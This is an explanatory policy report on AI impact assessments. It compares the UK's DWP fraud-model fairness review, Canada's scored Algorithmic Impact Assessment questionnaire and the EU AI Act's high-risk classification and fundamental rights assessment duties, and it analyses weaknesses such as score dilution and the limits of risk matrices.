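# Impact assessments for high-risk AI systems: risk tiers, independent expert review, and what assessments catch

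## What an AI impact assessment is and where it came from

An AI impact assessment is a written examination of whom an AI system could harm, how badly, and how to prevent it. The organisation responsible for the system writes it before deploying the system and updates it afterwards. Rules that require an assessment mostly apply to high-risk systems, meaning those whose errors could seriously affect a person's rights, safety, health or livelihood.

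The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment. A machine learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and a DWP employee reviews the high-scoring requests before any money is paid. The campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of people profiled at around a million in a year (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). Benefits are a natural test case because automated fraud detection has gone badly wrong before, with scandals in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia (Gilman, 2026).

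DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is the department's own assessment of how fairly the model treats different groups. The analysts used a year of scored requests, officials' decisions on the flagged ones, payment times, and the department's data on the claimants. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic the analysts could measure, and they had no usable data on sex or race. They also analysed nationality, couple status and reported illness, none of which matches a protected category in law.

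For each group, the analysts calculated two ratios against a comparison group. One compared how likely the model was to flag a request, and the other compared how likely a flag was to be right, meaning that an official then refused the payment.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
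| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The oldest group makes up about 0.1 per cent of the data, so its row deserves little weight. Where both ratios move the same way, DWP takes the gap as a sign that the model is following real fraud. Where the ratios move in different directions, as they do for older claimants and foreign nationals, DWP treats the gap as a problem to fix. It decided to keep the model running, because concern about discrimination was "minimal", and to retrain it to narrow the gaps. In reaching that view, the department relied on several safeguards, including that a human always makes the decision and does not know that the referral came from the model. Claimants whom the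 model flagged and an official then approved waited a median of one extra day.

These figures do not include the wrongful-flag rate, the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom a system flags anyway. Statisticians call this the false positive rate, and an honest claimant would care about it most. DWP measured the share of flags that were right, which can give a very different picture. Suppose 10,000 people ask for an advance, 300 of them fraudulently, and a model flags 500 requests, of which 150 are fraudulent. Then 70 per cent of the flags are wrong, but the wrongful-flag rate is only 3.6 per cent, because the model flagged 350 of the 9,700 honest people.

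DWP's ratios allow a lower bound on the gap in wrongful flags between age groups. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags equals the group's flag rate multiplied by the share of its flags that are wrong. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were flagged at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of their flags were wrong. So the share of claimants who were honest but flagged anyway was at least 2.8 times as high in the older group. The exact multiple depends on the absolute rates, which the assessment doesn't give.

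### Who does what, and in what order

A separate official record of the tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* and dated December 2025, lists no outside supplier. DWP is therefore both the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it on people. When an agency buys a system from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Each then has only part of the knowledge an assessment needs, because the vendor knows how it trained the model and the agency knows whose cases the model will score. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, addresses part of this problem through written "instructions for use". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines these as the information the provider gives the deployer about the system's intended purpose and proper use.

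An assessment starts by placing the system in a risk tier, which determines the duties that apply. Canada does this with a scored questionnaire. The Netherlands sorts systems more simply in its public register of government algorithms. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes Smart Check, a tool that labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and lists it under "impactful algorithms".

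The next step is to look for possible harms. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment and a data protection impact assessment, which EU and UK law require when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. One harm the city considered was that an investigation is unpleasant for someone who was entitled to the money. The city's analysts then compared the model, which used 15 data points about matters such as housing, income and assets, with caseworkers' existing practice. They found that the model treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

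Testing is followed by independent expert review, which Canada's rules call peer review. Qualified people who did not build the system examine the assessment and its evidence before launch. The Advances model had looser outside scrutiny, when the model was already live. IMA (2026), an update from the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that its staff visited DWP, saw classified material and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That settles whether nationality is an input, but it does not explain why the model flagged foreign nationals 2.27 times as often, since other details of a claim can vary with nationality and have the same effect.

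Someone then has to decide whether to launch the system, change it or drop it, and which mitigations (measures meant to make a harm less likely or less severe) to add. DWP kept its model. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check from April to July 2023 and then scrapped it because, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases, including one against women, remained after the city tried to remove them.

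Reassessment comes last, and means repeating the assessment on a schedule or after the system, its data or its use has changed. Strictly speaking, DWP's 2025 document belongs in this category because it covers a model already in service.

### Origins

Impact assessments come from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study how a proposed project would affect the "quality of the human environment" and report the results in an environmental impact statement. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, traces all later kinds of impact assessment to this law. Selbst notes that private firms have written these statements for as long as governments have, because the law also covered projects that needed federal money or permits. Lawmakers later copied the tool for privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing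 and police technology.

Some assessments modeled on the environmental kind left out part of its outside oversight. An environmental regulator can demand changes from a developer. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, describes a privacy impact assessment as a process in which an agency examines its own effect on privacy and then declares its own examination adequate. The European data protection assessment covers companies as well as public bodies, and it involves a regulator when the risk is high. But Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) objected in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the public never sees it and that it gives outside researchers no role.

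Their own proposal, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, was meant to restore those parts, but only for public agencies. Before committing to a system, an agency would publish its definition of "automated decision system", disclose the systems it had and those it planned to acquire, assess the likely effects on different communities, and explain how outside researchers could study the system once it was running. The public would then comment. Anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it before an oversight body or in court, and the agency would repeat the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

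Much of the proposal is meant to keep systems from escaping assessment. The definition should include a tool that assigns children to schools but not a spell-checker, and it should cover the people who supply the tool's input and read its output, since bias can enter there too. It should also apply however the agency acquired the system. Reisman and colleagues point to New Orleans, where the data company Palantir gave its platform to the police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy over test results and unequal effects. Reisman and colleagues acknowledge that without oversight agencies could treat an assessment as a formality, which is why they propose the right to challenge.

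Canada made an assessment, in the form of a questionnaire, compulsory for federal automated decisions in a directive that took effect in April 2020. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment once it applies. In guidance for organisations of any size or sector, the international standards body ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release.

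### Audits, conformity checks and benchmarks

People often use "audit" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes them mainly by timing and by who does the work. An audit usually comes after launch and checks a system's behaviour, or an organisation's compliance, against a stated standard. Regulators and professional auditors do broad audits. Researchers and journalists do narrower ones, often with access only to a system's inputs and outputs. In the best-known example, Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through three commercial face-analysis products and found that they misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. A year later, all three vendors had released versions with smaller gaps. An impact assessment starts earlier and has a wider scope, and the people who build or commission the system usually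 carry it out. They can examine the system's internal workings, but they also have an interest in the result.

A conformity check is narrower still. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets a specified set of the Act's requirements. Because the check tests only the product, a fraud model could pass and still do damage at an agency with too few staff to review its flags properly.

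Benchmark evaluations, which score a model on a fixed set of test tasks, provide evidence for an impact assessment but cannot replace it. Metcalf and colleagues make the same point about error rates on held-out data, which they consider essential but far from sufficient. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* illustrates this with face recognition. Better accuracy helps prevent the wrongful arrests that an inaccurate system can cause, but even an accurate system can frighten people away from a demonstration, and accuracy scores don't measure that harm.

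### Harms and impacts

Metcalf and colleagues distinguish between harms and impacts, which people ordinarily conflate. A harm is what a person suffers. An impact is what the assessment records, a measure that stands in for the harm and that institutions have agreed to act on. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much pollutant a project would add to a river, compared with the level without the project. The harm is the illness that follows, and linking the two takes a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater and a clinician who knows what it does to a body. In Data & Society's example of hiring software, the impact is unequal error rates for men and women, and the harm is that somebody unfairly misses out on a job.

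The impacts an assessment records can be far removed from the harms they stand for. In 2018 consultants wrote a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar. They recorded an impact on the right to security because the company might fail to find and remove accounts inciting violence. Metcalf and colleagues note that the report never mentioned the refugee crisis, in which some 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

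DWP's assessment has a less obvious version of the problem. Its one-day median delay covers only the flagged requests that officials later approved. The worst harm the system can cause is probably an official wrongly refusing an honest claimant, but the assessment leaves these claimants out of the delay figure and counts them as correct flags in the other calculation.

No checklist can fully prevent missed harms, because the usual way to find out whether an assessment has missed one is to do more assessing. Metcalf and colleagues call this "the assessor's regress". They propose a forum outside the organisation that draws on several kinds of expertise and on the people affected, and that has the power to order changes. DWP, by contrast, judged its own assessment. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) warn in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that finding a problem does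 not fix it, and they want procedures for redressing the harms an assessment identifies.

### Two purposes

Selbst describes two aims that scholars have for impact assessments. The first is to make builders think through the consequences of a system while its design is still easy to change. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that outsiders can hold them to account and lawmakers can write better rules later. Selbst expects the first aim to succeed only in organisations that feel some social obligation, because a firm that merely wants to comply will fill in the form without changing what it builds. Selbst considers the record useful in both cases.

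Each purpose has its own test of success. An assessment achieves the first if its findings lead to a changed design or a cancelled project. It achieves the second if outsiders can learn something from the record that they could not have found out otherwise, even if no system changes. DWP's assessment had some success on the first test because it led to a promise to retrain the model, although the model was already in live use. On the second, it gave outsiders ratios for each group that they can use in their own calculations, while the official record of the same model withholds its architecture, the description of its training data and how often the department uses it.

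## How a system is assigned to a risk tier

An error in the risk tier affects every later step of an assessment. A harmful system in a low tier may never go before an outside reviewer. A Canadian government department assigns the tier by answering a questionnaire and adding up the points. In the EU, the law lists the uses that count as high-risk, and the provider checks whether its system is meant for one of them.

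### Canada's questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the scoring requirement to government systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A model that estimates the probability of fraud and leaves the decision to an officer is covered, so DWP's Advances model would need a score if a Canadian department ran it. Simple rule-based software that replaces or assists human judgment is also covered, as are pilots that affect real clients. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. The directive also excludes national security systems and systems that predate April 2020 and have not changed significantly since.

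The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final result. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
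| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these, and the other 67 are for measures such as testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its raw score. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so in whole points the rule is:

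- mitigation score of 61 or less: final score = raw score
- mitigation score of 62 or more: final score = 0.85 × raw score

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) 26 to 50, Level III (high) 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) 76 and above.

A system with a raw score of 95, or 56 per cent, is at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 60 points, it would stay at Level III. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is a little above a cut-off. A Level III system can drop to Level II only if its raw score is no more than about 59 per cent.

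Because the threshold is all-or-nothing, a team with 61 mitigation points has a strong reason to find one more measure it can claim, while a team with 30 gains nothing on its score from adding a few. The deduction also does not depend on which harm a measure addresses, so points for protecting privacy can lower the tier of a system whose main danger is wrongly refusing people money. A department could score zero on consultation and still qualify for the deduction, since the other measures are worth 67 points.

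The measures the directive requires at each level do not lower the level by themselves. But the department answers the mitigation questions again before launch, and complying with those measures may have earned it more mitigation points by then. A system could therefore start at Level III, get the safeguards required at that level, and launch at Level II.

### How a severe harm gets diluted

The bigger problem is that the scores are added together. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, whose effects on rights, health and income are as bad as the questionnaire allows, gets 60 points. If it scores nothing elsewhere, its total is 36 per cent, which puts it in Level II, "moderate impact". To reach Level III, it would need roughly 26 more points from questions about matters such as where its data comes from or whether the project needs new legal authority.

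Data questions can raise the tier of a fairly harmless system. The maximum score for data alone is 55 points, or 33 per cent, which is also Level II. In principle, a system could score nothing for impact or decision and still reach Level III, because the remaining areas are worth 109 points, or 64 per cent.

No real system would look quite like any of these. Software that makes weighty decisions about people will usually draw on personal data from several sources, so it will score points in both places. The data questions also serve a separate purpose, because handling personal information is a risk to privacy whatever the decision. But Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the Treasury Board, the part of government that maintains the tool, sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is relative to the others.

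The tool has no rule that sets a minimum level for a system based on a single severe answer. Such a rule would prevent the worst cases in which low scores elsewhere dilute that answer. For example, the most severe answer to any question about rights, health or livelihood could put a system in at least Level III, whatever its other scores.

The Government of Canada instructs respondents who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that unknown risks lower the risk score. A team that hasn't checked whether its system works worse for disabled people gets a lower risk score than a team that checked and found that it does. The first assessment, at the start of design, is likely to be affected most because so little is settled by then. The second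 should correct some of the error if the team has learned the answers.

### A published score

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the questionnaire's results for a real system. Each year, new information about old claims leads to around 300,000 recalculations of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the cases where the model predicted no change and concentrate on the rest.

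The model scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, where the rules require neither peer review nor human involvement in individual decisions. The department had 29 mitigation points and got no deduction. Adding up the published answers by topic gives this breakdown:

| Topic | Points |
|---|---|
| Data | 18 |
| Impact, including the type of automation | 9 |
| Reasons for automation | 2 |
| Type of decision | 1 |

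Data accounted for 60 per cent of the model's score. The model received 4 points for using personal information, 4 for combining several sources and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. It received only 1 point for its effect on people's economic interests, which the department rated as "little to no impact".

The department explains that rating by saying that the model identifies no-change claims with 90 per cent accuracy, and that the worst case is a claimant who was due a higher benefit but whose file the model marks as unchanged. The 90 per cent figure is ambiguous. If it is the share of "no change" predictions that were right, then one in ten of the closed cases should have led to a change, and some of those people were owed money. The department makes random manual checks, and officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but a person who doesn't know that a recalculation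 was due has little reason to ask. The department nonetheless described the effects as reversible and brief, and said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable.

Two of the other answers appear to contradict each other. In the risk section, the department said that the system would interface with other IT systems. In the mitigation section, it earned a point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. The department may, for example, have read "system" differently in the two sections, but both answers count toward the score. Elsewhere, it used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain three ratings: how long the effects last, how they bear on people's rights, and how they bear on equality and privacy.

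An analyst in the branch that runs the benefit filled in the form, and the branch has less work to do if the score is low. Reviewers may check the answers later, though Level I systems don't get a review. Treasury Board staff offer advice, but agencies don't have to take it. One Treasury Board official told Kaye that assessments tend to be stronger when agencies do, and that quality had improved since the early years, when IT departments often did the work without anyone who knew about law or social effects.

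The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so its 30 points don't translate exactly to the current scale, but they allow a rough check on the dilution problem. If the model kept its 18 points for data and 2 for the reasons behind the project, but scored the current maximum of 60 for impact and decision together, its total would be 80 out of 169, or 47 per cent. A system with this ordinary data profile would therefore be Level II even with the worst possible effects on claimants.

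### The case for scoring

The flaws above are easy to find because the department published each answer with its points. An outsider can work out that data outweighed everything else, or notice that two answers conflict. If a panel of experts simply declared a system "moderate", there would be much less to check. People can also dispute a specific weight and change it when the scoring uses points, and the Treasury Board has revised the questionnaire several times.

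Scoring is also cheap. A team that already understands its system can answer the 106 questions without hiring consultants, and the government lets anyone reuse the tool under an open licence. Two departments that give the same answers always get the same level. But two teams may answer differently about the same system, because questions such as "Are stakes of the decisions very high?" are open to interpretation, so the resulting score can look more precise than it is.

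These benefits depend on departments completing the form. Kaye counted 22 published assessments in 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Whatever one thinks of the score, the assessments were valuable to lawyers who represent immigrants because they were the main public source of information on the systems that help decide their clients' cases.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

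The EU assigns risk levels without adding up points. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels, from highest to lowest: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and systems with minimal or no risk. Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One route to the high-risk tier is through product safety. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that product. An AI component in a surgical robot could qualify. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this route, so software that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety.

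The other route, which matters more for decisions about people, is Annex III of the Act. It lists specific uses in eight areas, and a system intended for one of those uses is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely by comparing faces with a database |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or water supply |
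| Education | Deciding who gets into a school or university |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for benefits, or credit scoring |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum or visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, or influencing how people vote |

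A system must match a listed use, not just fall within one of these areas. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under conditions set by the Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They came out in May 2026, more than three months after the 2 February deadline mentioned in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, wrote in July that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October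 2026).

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Prohibiting those uses in the terms of service would not exempt the system if the provider's examples or sales material promote them. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, for instance if a welfare office uses a general chatbot to judge benefit claims.

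Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so by itself it does not change the classification. DWP, by contrast, offered the fact that an official always decides as one of its main reassurances about its Advances model. One of the European Commission's examples is a very similar system, which looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for a human to investigate. The Commission considers it high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

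The Canadian model for deciding which recalculations to close would probably be high-risk in the EU, although it got the lowest of four levels in Canada. The Commission lists unemployment benefits as essential benefits, and it treats later checks for overpayment or underpayment as part of eligibility. The model's 18 data points and the department's optimistic ratings would be irrelevant, because its purpose alone is enough to trigger the duties.

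But a list can also exclude systems that closely resemble the ones it covers. Annex III covers fraud detection in benefit applications, but its credit-scoring entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. It covers tools that assess people's claims for essential benefits, but not those that assess companies' claims for reimbursement. Tax relief falls outside the benefits entry because it is not legally a benefit, even though a poor household may depend on it just as much. Canada's questionnaire handles some of these cases better because it covers administrative decisions about businesses as well as individuals, and its questions concern effects instead of legal categories. A harmful use that nobody thought to list stays outside Annex III until the Commission adds it.

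### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some systems match a listed use but have little influence on anyone's fate, such as a program that translates benefit applications. Article 6(3) lets the provider treat such a system as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, without changing the substance.
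- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a claim.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify for the exemption, but not if it labels some documents as more useful than others. Giving an official general information about the law counts as preparation, but making a recommendation on the particular case does not. Providers also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses components that jointly influence a decision as one system. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

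A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using such details to predict who will commit fraud is. This rule excludes most systems that score individuals, including any like DWP's. A system can also lose the exemption because it profiles staff. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions is excluded because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

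The exemption is weakest where it relies on what a human is supposed to do. Under the draft, a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits can be exempt, because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and a busy official reads nothing else, the system has in effect decided the case. The Commission says that a provider can't get an exemption merely by adding a requirement that a human be involved, but in this example the exemption depends largely on the required review. A provider can describe that review in its instructions, but it can't ensure that the official reads the reports.

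Providers also judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition they rely on, and why the system does no profiling. They must then register it in an EU database and, if asked, show the written assessment to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules. But no separate test checks whether the system is dangerous, and the law may treat a system that meets a condition as safe enough even if some risk remains.

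Canada and the EU both leave the initial classification to someone who benefits from a low tier. In Canada, that person rates how bad the effects will be, which is a matter of opinion and easy to understate. In the EU, the classification depends on what the system is for and how it contributes to a decision, and an authority can check much of that against documents. The EU's method is therefore harder to manipulate for the uses on its list, but it misses any that are not listed.

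### How often classification fails

A list works only if organisations can tell whether it covers their systems. In its 2023 study *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, tried to classify 106 business systems under the AI Act. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, but the remaining 40 per cent were unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

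The study predates the Act's final text and the Commission's examples, so the share of unclear cases may well be lower now. The draft guidance on Annex III settles many particular cases, but it needs more than 140 pages to interpret a short list. The 40 per cent figure measures admitted doubt, not error. To measure reliability, researchers would have to ask several teams to classify the same systems independently and count how often they agreed. The same experiment would be just as useful for Canada's questionnaire.

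Organisations that set their own tiers often use a third method, the risk matrix. A matrix puts likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, divides each into a few bands, and gives every cell a rating such as low, medium or high. This fits a common definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

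The trouble is that the bands throw away most of the information. Suppose likelihood is low below 1 per cent, medium up to 10 per cent and high above that, while severity is low for a loss under £100, medium up to £1,000 and high above that. In a typical layout, low likelihood with high severity rates as medium, and high likelihood with medium severity rates as high. Now compare two harms to a benefit claimant:

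| Harm | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal leading to eviction | 0.9% | £20,000 | Medium | £180 |
| Late payment leading to bank charges | 11% | £110 | High | £12.10 |

The matrix ranks the bank charges above the eviction, although the expected loss from the eviction is about 15 times as large. Narrower bands would reduce this problem but wouldn't remove it.

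In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that risk matrices can give identical ratings to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the most severe harms are the rarest. Cox argued that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI systems plausibly fit this pattern, with frequent small errors and occasional ruinous ones.

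Canada's questionnaire loses information in a similar way, although it doesn't use a matrix. Respondents say how large the effects on people "will likely be", which combines likelihood and severity in one answer. If a system has no effect on most people but severely harms a few, the department can truthfully answer "little to no impact", because that is the likely result for any one person. The EU's list avoids this error because it doesn't require an estimate. The provider of a benefits system has to treat the system as high-risk even if the provider believes that serious mistakes will be rare.

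## How the duties grow with the tier

Canada adds duties to an automated system as its risk level rises. The EU imposes most of its duties at a single threshold, on every system that counts as high-risk, and the US federal government does much the same for its own agencies. All three appeal to proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match the harm a system could do.

### Canada's four levels

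Some duties apply at every level. Under the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, every department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, set up tests for bias before launch, monitor the system's results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

Other duties increase with the level. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the government's consultation draft for that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ in places. The row on contingency plans comes from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

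| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Same | Also points to the published explanation | Same as III |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works, published online | Also a personal explanation for anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
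| Human involvement | Staff check quality and can override the system, but it can decide alone | Same | A human makes the final decision | Same as III |
| Training | General training for each role | Same | Also technical, and repeated | Same as III |
| Contingency plans | None | None | Plans for when the system is unavailable | Same as III |
| Equality analysis | None | Effects on different groups, and measures to address them | Same as II | Same as II |
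| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so only Level IV systems need approval from politicians.

Level I used to carry far fewer duties. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department had to publish an explanation of common results, but it didn't have to notify anyone, train its staff or get a senior official's approval. The 2024 draft added all three. It also removed an option at the higher levels that let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, it added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system,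 and to use those records to correct problems.

The most expensive step is probably the one from Level II to Level III, because a human must then make every final decision. Employment and Social Development Canada's Level I model for unemployment benefit handles around 300,000 recalculations a year. If it were at Level III and each decision took an officer five minutes, the department would need 25,000 hours of work a year, or about 15 full-time staff. That yearly cost could cancel much of the saving that justified building the model, whereas an outside review is a one-off cost.

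Those hours provide little protection if officers approve whatever the model suggests. EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, advises that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design, and that high-risk processing needs "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" arrangements. Canada's draft calls for officers at the upper two levels to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, but it sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, so two departments could both comply while giving claimants very different protection.

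### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

In the EU, the provider of any high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from some deployers. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists them: public bodies, private organisations that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance. The insurance category covers only life and health insurance, and Article 27 excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

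The duty therefore depends on both what a system does and who uses it. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whoever uses it. A city council that uses it must assess the effect on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same product generally doesn't have to, although a wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much. The supermarket still has other duties under the Act, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the software.

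Under Article 27(1), the assessment must set out:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- for how long and how often it will use the system;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific harms likely to affect them, taking into account the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

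A deployer can write most of this from its own files. The specific harms are much harder to describe, because the deployer may never have seen the training data or test results and has to rely on what the provider discloses. The list also doesn't require the deployer to measure anything. An agency in DWP's position could cover all six items without calculating a wrongful-flag rate or explaining why the system's benefits justify the harms it listed.

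The deployer must finish the assessment before it starts using the system, notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, and update the document when any of the six elements changes. It doesn't have to wait for the authority's approval. Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider. This avoids duplicate work, but a provider writing for all its customers can't know about local conditions, such as a three-month backlog of appeals at one welfare office.

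On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, with a notice explaining who must complete one and when. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool. A common form should make assessments easier to compare, but the Canadian questionnaire shows that people can still give optimistic answers on a standard form.

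Many of these deployers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment because they process personal data. Under Article 27(4), if that assessment already meets one of the article's requirements, the fundamental rights assessment complements it, so deployers don't have to repeat the work. The two assessments overlap only partly. A data protection assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and Article 27(1) doesn't mention either. But an agency with accurate, lawfully held data can still harm people's rights, for example if its staff can't explain a refusal well enough for the claimant to appeal.

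Catalonia's data protection authority has worked on a method that combines both assessments. In October 2026 it released free software for the fundamental rights assessment (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect, gives each right four risk ratings, and then adds mitigations and recalculates the remaining risk. The method behind the software dates from January 2025, and its developers tried it on four real cases. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at Politecnico di Torino, led the work, and the university said the cases showed that avoiding long checklists could streamline the procedure. The authority warns that the results depend on the information the organisation enters.

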